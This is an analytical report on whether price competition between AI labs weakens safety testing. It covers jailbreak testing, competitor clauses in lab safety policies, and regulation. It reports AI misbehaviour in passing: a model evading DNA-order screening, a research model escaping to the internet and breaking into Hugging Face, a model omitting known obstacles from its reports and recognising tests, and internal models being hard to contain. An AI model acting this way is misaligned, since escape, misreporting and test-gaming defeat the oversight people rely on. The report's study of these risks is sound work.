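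SecureBio's tests suggest that Astra's safeguards were also stricter than its predecessor's. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered fewer harmless ones, 95.3% instead of 99%. So during a price war, OpenAI released a model that was more likely to refuse biologists' harmless requests. SecureBio had seen good reason for caution in June, when a version of Sol with fewer restrictions found a way to evade some systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though the method would be inconvenient in practice (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*).

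Automated testing has grown a great deal. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects. The figure is measured in hours on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and 10,000 of those chips would take about three days to do that much work. OpenAI reports 200,000 hours for Astra, but this covers only one part of the work, and OpenAI's attacking software had become more efficient, so the lower figure doesn't show that the company tried less hard.

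OpenAI also spent longer than three days testing GPT-5.6. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system, and the company continued testing during the limited preview. That extra time was not entirely OpenAI's choice, since Lawfare reported that the government had asked it to limit the release.

### Do cheaper models get less scrutiny?

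OpenAI documented GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix that names no outside tester but reports substantial testing by OpenAI itself. In one test, OpenAI replayed 50,319 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and found 42 cases of more serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it skipped the most advanced biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. It also left Luna out of its tests of whether a model can control what appears in its visible reasoning, as it had with earlier small models.

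This is reasonable if a cheaper model can do less harm. On a set of recently disclosed software flaws, Astra built working attacks for 31.5%, GPT-6 Sol for 5.5% and Luna for none. The cheaper models were easier to trick, however. When OpenAI tried to jailbreak the models into helping with the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2% of the time, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. (These figures leave out the filters that protect the models in use.)

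The case for lighter testing can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes both models as products of methods similar to Astra's. One week later, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly equal to Astra. In September OpenAI judged GPT-6 Sol to be below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but eight weeks later GPT-6.2 Sol was above it. A lab that decides how much to test a model by its price or place in the range, rather than by what it can do, will sooner or later test a dangerous model as if it were harmless.

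Anthropic seems to draw less of a distinction. Besides the full card for Sonnet 5, it reported outside hacking tests by AISI for Opus 5, which was weaker at hacking than Mythos 5. Nolan reports that Anthropic told *Fortune* that Opus 5.5 had undergone its most rigorous alignment testing to date. Anthropic also gave the model the same tier of safeguards as the more expensive Fable 5.1. "Most rigorous" is the company's own description and doesn't show how many days the tests took. Still, this is the best counterexample to the idea that a price war weakens testing, because Anthropic cut the price of Opus in the same announcement.

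Neither lab's cheap models are the worst case, since SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, one of its leading products, with no safety information at all.

### When have labs stopped or held back?

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During the pause, it released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the pause took time from its research but did not interrupt its sales. Releasing these cheaper models was consistent with the pause, because they were not the ones that had caused the alarm, but the continued sales make the pause weaker evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety.

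OpenAI had already paused Astra's training earlier in the year, after a safety incident involving other models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. By the time Astra was ready, OpenAI's precautions included a new alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Testing at this stage matters because several of the year's incidents happened inside labs, before any customer had access.

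Since the September pause, OpenAI has also started writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Staff must now review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures are too new for outsiders to know how often a review will delay a launch.

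OpenAI's decision to call off GPT-6.1 Astra in October is stronger evidence, because that model was close to sale. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new model's card, relays OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. When OpenAI found that the new models also resisted jailbreaks less well, it tightened their refusals before release, so the tests did change the product. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz takes this to mean that similar scores are now less informative.

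Both leading labs may be holding back more than one model. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

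If this is right, competition has not forced the labs to sell every model they build. A lab can wait more easily when it already has a good model on sale, as both did in November. It can also use an unreleased model for its own research, so it still benefits from a model it holds back from customers. Waiting will be harder if a rival releases a model of that strength first.

### The dispute over contact with METR

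On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

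The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public facts don't settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and METR considers it reasonable for labs to check outside reports for confidential details. But METR's June evaluation depended on what OpenAI was willing to tell it, and METR counted OpenAI's sharing of internal incidents as a reassuring sign about the company's practices. If employees have since become nervous about speaking to evaluators, outside testing could become less thorough even if the schedule isn't shortened.

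### Did competition cause the change?

Automation partly explains why testing has become shorter. A search that takes three days on 10,000 chips might once have taken people months, if they could have done it at all. But automation explains much less about Apollo's three days of testing, because Apollo had results from thousands of runs and still thought the time was too short to draw firm conclusions.

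Smaller steps between models also explain some of the change. If OpenAI changes a model slightly, it can rerun the old tests and look for differences, which is roughly what it did in the appendix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Spending six months testing each of eight releases would be wasteful. But a model's ability can change a lot even when its version number changes only slightly, as happened with GPT-6.1 Sol.

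The direct testimony about rivalry comes from 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that eight anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Some of them may have had grievances, although eight is a fair number of sources. They didn't name Anthropic as a rival, even though it was about to overtake OpenAI among business customers, so they probably had in mind the general race for the best model more than the competition for corporate contracts.

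For 2026 the evidence is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI launched Astra two days after another lab launched Fable 5.1, and the two labs released cheaper models on the same day in September. Woolf considers GPT-6 Sol a "dud" on performance and describes GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, as the fix. If Woolf is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry the replacement, but none of this evidence shows that it cut a test short.

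No one quoted in these reports blames low prices for shorter testing. Cutting the price of an existing model requires no new tests, so OpenAI could cut Luna's price by 80% in July without additional work from its safety staff. Any pressure on testing from the price war would have come with new models such as GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, because the companies couldn't offer their lower prices until testing was finished.

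## Do labs' safety policies loosen when a competitor moves first?

OpenAI's safety policy lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model and protects it poorly. Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, but since February 2026 it has committed to delays only in situations that depend on what its competitors do. No lab is known to have used such a competitor clause to justify a release, but the leading labs now launch their top models within days of each other, so each could easily claim that another moved first.

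### What did Anthropic promise before 2026?

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The first version made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe.

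In October 2024 Anthropic added a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the existing risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had this competitor clause six months before OpenAI added one, and its promise to pause was weaker than many people remember.

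Anthropic has also relaxed its rules without citing a rival. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in 2024 it extended one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had, it said, forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It gave reasons for both changes, and the first may have improved testing. But Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever its board agrees, so it can loosen the policy without a competitor clause.

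### What changed in February 2026?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the old structure with one that separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps this division.

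The two lists differ most for the most capable models. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters no weaker than its first constitutional classifiers. This is a real minimum, and it has become much cheaper to meet since Anthropic cut the cost of its filters. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, thorough internal monitoring, alignment assessments and published reports for such models. It expects to lead the industry but won't guarantee how safe such a model would be.

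Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It will report whether it has met them and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

### When must Anthropic delay a model?

An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and these apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the rate of progress.

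The first commitment applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and it must delay until it can. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it does.

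| Does Anthropic have a clear lead? | Can all relevant competitors make a strong safety case? | Does the appendix require a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Does not matter | Yes, until Anthropic makes its own strong case or loses the lead |
| No | Yes | Yes, until Anthropic matches or exceeds their protections |
| No | No, or Anthropic can't tell | No |

The last row describes a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when outsiders most need someone to slow down. More competitors also make the second commitment less likely to apply. Suppose Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each relevant rival, independently of the others. Its chance of getting that evidence about all of them is 64% with two rivals and 33% with five.

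This could matter soon, because Anthropic has warned investors that such an acceleration may be imminent. The company would struggle to show clear evidence of a lead when its rivals release top models so soon after its own.

The third commitment is looser and covers any model. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime.

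Some procedural limits remain even in a close race. Anthropic may argue that the overall danger is high but that its own model adds little to it. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must explain how its protections compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These reports come out every three to six months, so a model that stays on top for ten weeks could be released and overtaken between two of them, but Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

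In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may pause even when the appendix doesn't require it, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Neither statement commits the company to pausing in those cases.

### What does OpenAI's clause allow?

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it immediately drew criticism. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The clause allows an exception to these rules, but OpenAI must take several steps to use it.

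OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has developed or released a model at one of those levels without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only in the same area of risk, and only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. It must also share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

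These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's when a competitor doesn't disclose its safeguards. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without safety information. If the model had crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds, OpenAI would have needed to establish what safeguards SpaceXAI used before weakening its own, and the missing information would have made that harder. Under Anthropic's appendix, the same lack of information would make it easier for Anthropic to go ahead. If SpaceXAI were close to a highly capable model, Anthropic would lack strong evidence that all its competitors were careful, so its second commitment wouldn't apply.

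OpenAI's framework also has its Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards, when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this routine judgement publicly. A competitor's careless release could therefore influence what OpenAI considers sufficient without OpenAI invoking its clause.

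OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitor clauses don't let them skip tests. OpenAI still has to run its automated capability tests on every model the framework covers, and Anthropic still has to report evidence about what its models can do. But OpenAI's rules for those tests set no minimum number of days, so it could give an evaluator three days without breaking them. The rules also call for outside testing only where it is available and feasible.

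### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has no competitor clause. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI can't deploy it without further protection, whatever its rivals have done. However, when OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

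On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Astra seemed close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then required a new kind of monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. So the first known step in the revision made OpenAI's rules stricter and more expensive during a price war.

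In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify them. The competitor clause in the 2025 version remains in effect until OpenAI replaces that version.

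The people who apply the policy may have changed as well. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on a release, and a weaker team would leave it with fewer specialists to warn that the conditions for using the clause had not been met.

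### What about Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI?

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because Google doesn't have to show that a particular rival has behaved badly.

The most serious threshold in Meta's February 2025 framework concerned models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same thing, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable the attack. A threshold like this can therefore loosen when a competitor moves first, even though the policy has no clause about competitors.

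A lab can prevent this by fixing the comparison to a date, so that a rival's new model doesn't change the baseline. OpenAI's governance framework measures how much a model would help a novice make a known weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its example of a baseline.

SpaceXAI's risk management framework, published in August 2025, set numerical limits, including one that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. Such a limit doesn't change when a rival releases a model. But outsiders can check whether a model meets it only if the company publishes the result, which SpaceXAI didn't do for Grok 4.5.

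All three texts date from 2025. Later versions may differ, since California now requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features such policies share, but stresses that each policy takes its own approach.

### Should a careful lab stop alone?

Anthropic argues that if one lab paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence other developers. OpenAI made a similar argument on 30 November 2026, when it proposed shared limits on AI development. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground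 and described its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage.

This argument applies much more strongly to a long pause than to a few more weeks of tests. A lab that stopped training for two years would probably fall behind the frontier, but one that delayed a model by three weeks would lose far less and could continue its safety research in the meantime.

The argument also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95% of those who tried. If all 100 would switch to a rival's model without safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards would prevent nothing. But if 40 wouldn't switch, perhaps because they don't know about the other model or can't get access to it, dropping the safeguards would let 38 more people succeed. OpenAI would have to estimate how many would switch before it could honestly say dropping the safeguards wouldn't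 increase the overall risk.

A rival's carelessness is a much worse excuse when the danger is an accident rather than misuse. If two labs' models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%, nearly double the risk from one lab. Anthropic's appendix uses the same criteria for misuse and accidents to determine whether a delay is compulsory, although the company's risk reports have to assess each threat.

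Critics also worry that labs will cite each other's weaker safeguards to justify loosening their own. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the competitor should limit this. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and the weakest lab scored 50, the other labs could all fall to 51 but no further, provided they all had OpenAI's rule and followed it accurately. That would still be a large loss of protection if they had started at 90.

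Now suppose each lab overrates its own safeguards by five points. The first lab falls to a true score of 46, believing it is at 51. The second cites that drop to justify its own and falls to 42, believing it is at 47. The first can then cite the second, and so on. This can happen even if both labs act in good faith, because each judges for itself whether its safeguards are better than the other's. OpenAI's promise to share evidence is therefore very important, and outside evaluators would need enough access to check that evidence.

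Conditional promises can help when labs already want to be careful. In the game between two labs, there was a range in which each lab preferred to test as long as the other did. A credible promise to match a careful competitor, like Anthropic's second commitment, could help both labs settle on testing. It would not stop a competitor that would rush regardless of what other labs did.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

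On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also note that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. They counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, including computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark.

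The signers range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably disagree on what Anthropic should do instead. Some would like it to stop, while others may mainly object that it asks for limits on everybody but keeps building. The statement is therefore stronger evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of support for any particular promise.

Anthropic's best defense is its policy's argument that a careful lab does more good by staying at the frontier than by leaving it. Its 2023 policy made pausing the default, while its 2026 policy makes pausing only something to consider, except in two rather unlikely situations. The defense would be more convincing if Anthropic had kept a binding promise to pause when waiting has little downside. For example, it could have kept the old default for delays of up to a month without much risk of ceding the frontier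 to competitors.

The organisers' complaint about February is accurate, but it leaves out the 2024 footnote in which Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. The bigger change in 2026 was that Anthropic no longer had to show that a rival had been careless before going ahead.

### Has a lab ever used its clause?

OpenAI has to announce any use of its clause, and it isn't known to have done so. When it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It didn't lower that bar even though Anthropic had a top model on sale. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence about the advisory group's ordinary judgements of baseline risk, because OpenAI can make those without announcing them.

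Anthropic's case is harder to classify because no competitor's launch triggered the change. Anthropic loosened its commitments because it feared that a careful lab might pause while reckless ones took over, a situation that it says "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

None of these rules refers to price cuts or lost sales. Anthropic comes closest when it admits that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It also considers cost when deciding whether to copy a competitor's protection. OpenAI's clause depends only on a rival's dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. If a rival took some of OpenAI's customers by cutting prices, OpenAI would have no additional grounds under its framework to weaken a safeguard.

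## What could stop competition from weakening safety testing?

California and the European Union already have laws on testing frontier models, but neither sets a minimum testing period. Most of the stronger remedies are voluntary promises or bills that Congress hasn't passed. A remedy that binds every seller is much more useful than one that binds a few, because a lab loses hardly any customers by testing for longer when its competitors are bound too.

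| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who it covers | Who checks | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Anyone who sells the most capable models in the EU | European Commission | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mainly large frontier developers | State attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new state office | No |
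| Federal access framework | Voluntary | Labs that take part | Federal agencies | Not formally |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Auditors the companies hire | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Proposals | Developers of advanced models | A new regulator | Yes |

### What does the law require now?

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and its main requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can no longer legally publish a covered model's safety report 22 days after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

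But each lab writes its own framework, so a lab that promises evaluators three days and gives them three days has obeyed the law. The law also allows OpenAI's competitor clause. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without safety information six months after the law took effect. This may be a failure of enforcement, depending on whether the model meets the law's definition.

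Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes testing, safety frameworks and system cards as already required by California and New York law. New York's act closely follows California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, which was the part most likely to delay a launch.

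The EU's rules are stricter. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models there must evaluate them, including by having testers attack them, and reduce the serious risks they find. A voluntary code of practice adds detail and calls for outside evaluation, with some exceptions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third, a fine in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion, several times what a three-week delay would cost. How strongly this deters companies from shortening tests depends on whether the Commission can prove that a short test was inadequate.

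CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, warns that governments still disagree on key definitions and on what the rules should cover. These details matter because a law that covers only models trained with more than a set number of calculations will miss a dangerous model if a lab finds a way to train it with fewer.

### What does the federal government do before a release?

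On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to create a framework under which labs would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for this access period. The order assigned the framework to a group led by the National Security Agency (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

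A 30-day wait would help outside evaluators a great deal if every lab observed it. They could work at the same time as the government, and Apollo would have had ten times as long to test Astra. By the method used earlier for a three-week delay, the wait would cost Anthropic about $275 million to $550 million in lost revenue per top model. That is a lot for a lab to lose by waiting alone, but if all the labs waited, none would lose customers to the others.

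The framework is voluntary, but a lab that refuses takes a risk, since the government used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Secrecy is a bigger weakness, because outsiders can't tell what the government tests for, whether a lab must fix the problems testers find, or whether all labs are treated the same. An agency concerned with national security will probably focus most on hacking and weapons, and less on whether a model follows a customer's instructions.

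Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the framework would reportedly limit even the lab's own employees' access to the model during the review. Waiting would then set the lab back more, because it could make less use of the model in its own research. The limit would also close a gap in most other rules, which let staff rely on a powerful model before anyone outside the lab has checked it.

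### Will the White House accord make labs more careful?

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that a company should have: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all their reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

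The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. On 3 December the companies and the administration set the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against. The deadlines are official, but the accord is still nonbinding, as *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes, quoting Semafor.

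The accord includes SpaceXAI, which had the weakest recent record on publishing safety information, but leaves out every Chinese lab and the companies that host open-weight models. Its audits cover whether a company's controls work, but not whether testers had enough time with a particular model, so a lab could pass its audit and still rush a launch.

Companies that pick their own auditors may choose lenient ones, as drivers do with emissions tests. Draft rules that Anthropic proposed in June would require developers to use at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would prevent "evaluator shopping" through a system of ratings and assignments, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Adding these provisions would make the accord much stronger.

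Many advocacy groups doubt that any voluntary system is enough. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

### What would the bills in Congress change?

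*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a big change from a bipartisan draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

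Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by requiring labs to get approval before selling an advanced model. Thorough testing already delays a lab's launch, but under the Act poor testing could delay it too, because the regulator might require more tests. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican, backs it. Its sponsors released an outline in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, and it is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, Hashim and colleagues report, which is enough time for Anthropic to release seven more top models if it kept replacing them every ten weeks.

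None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Eleven other AI bills passed House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

A regulator would also need a reliable way to decide which models are dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for federal rules on this point. OpenAI described in detail how federal law would override state law, but said much less about measurement methods, danger thresholds and who would do the assessing. The same gap would affect MONITOR. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. A lab could easily challenge in court any judgement a regulator made from that result.

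Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the four risks that, in June, he wanted the tests to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Business customers don't pay for most of these tests, so a legal minimum would add most by requiring them.

### Could the labs agree to slow down?

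In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI would have given up unusually little by pausing training at that moment, because it could have used the chips to serve customers.

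Days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a fuller proposal with three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each lab, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the second depends on rivals and the third on China.

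*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would include a waiting period. A lab that built a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version.

This wait would not directly delay sales, because a lab could sell the new model on the first day while keeping it away from its own researchers. The rule would reduce the reward for being first in the research race and give testers a few weeks before a model starts to influence its successor. It would not stop a lab from rushing a launch to win customers, so it would have to come with Amodei's other proposals, which include mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.

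In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model to estimate how much the speed limit would slow things down. Lifland assumed that the limit starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
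| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. The wait would delay full automation of AI research by about its own length, and automation of white-collar work by up to about twice that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and would prefer to cap the computing power labs use for AI research. On that view, the speed limit is worth having mainly as practice.

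On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed another kind of limit. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and pass each threshold only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition, crediting it with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The company suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal includes no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. Perplexity also misses much of what a model learns later by trial and error, such as how to work through a long task, so a lab could stay under the limit and still build a much stronger agent.

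Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what "pacing" means in practice, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. The two companies' proposals support the first point, since they limit different things.

### Would an agreement between labs be legal?

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main legal obstacle in the US is the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing as illegal whatever the reason for it. A joint decision to delay new products is also risky because it looks like an agreement to limit supply. Such a delay makes customers wait longer, and each company faces less pressure to compete because it knows its rivals are waiting too.

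Such an agreement can be illegal even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Europe has similar rules, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That case is also a reason to worry about letting labs settle safety standards among themselves, since rivals can agree on weak standards as easily as strong ones.

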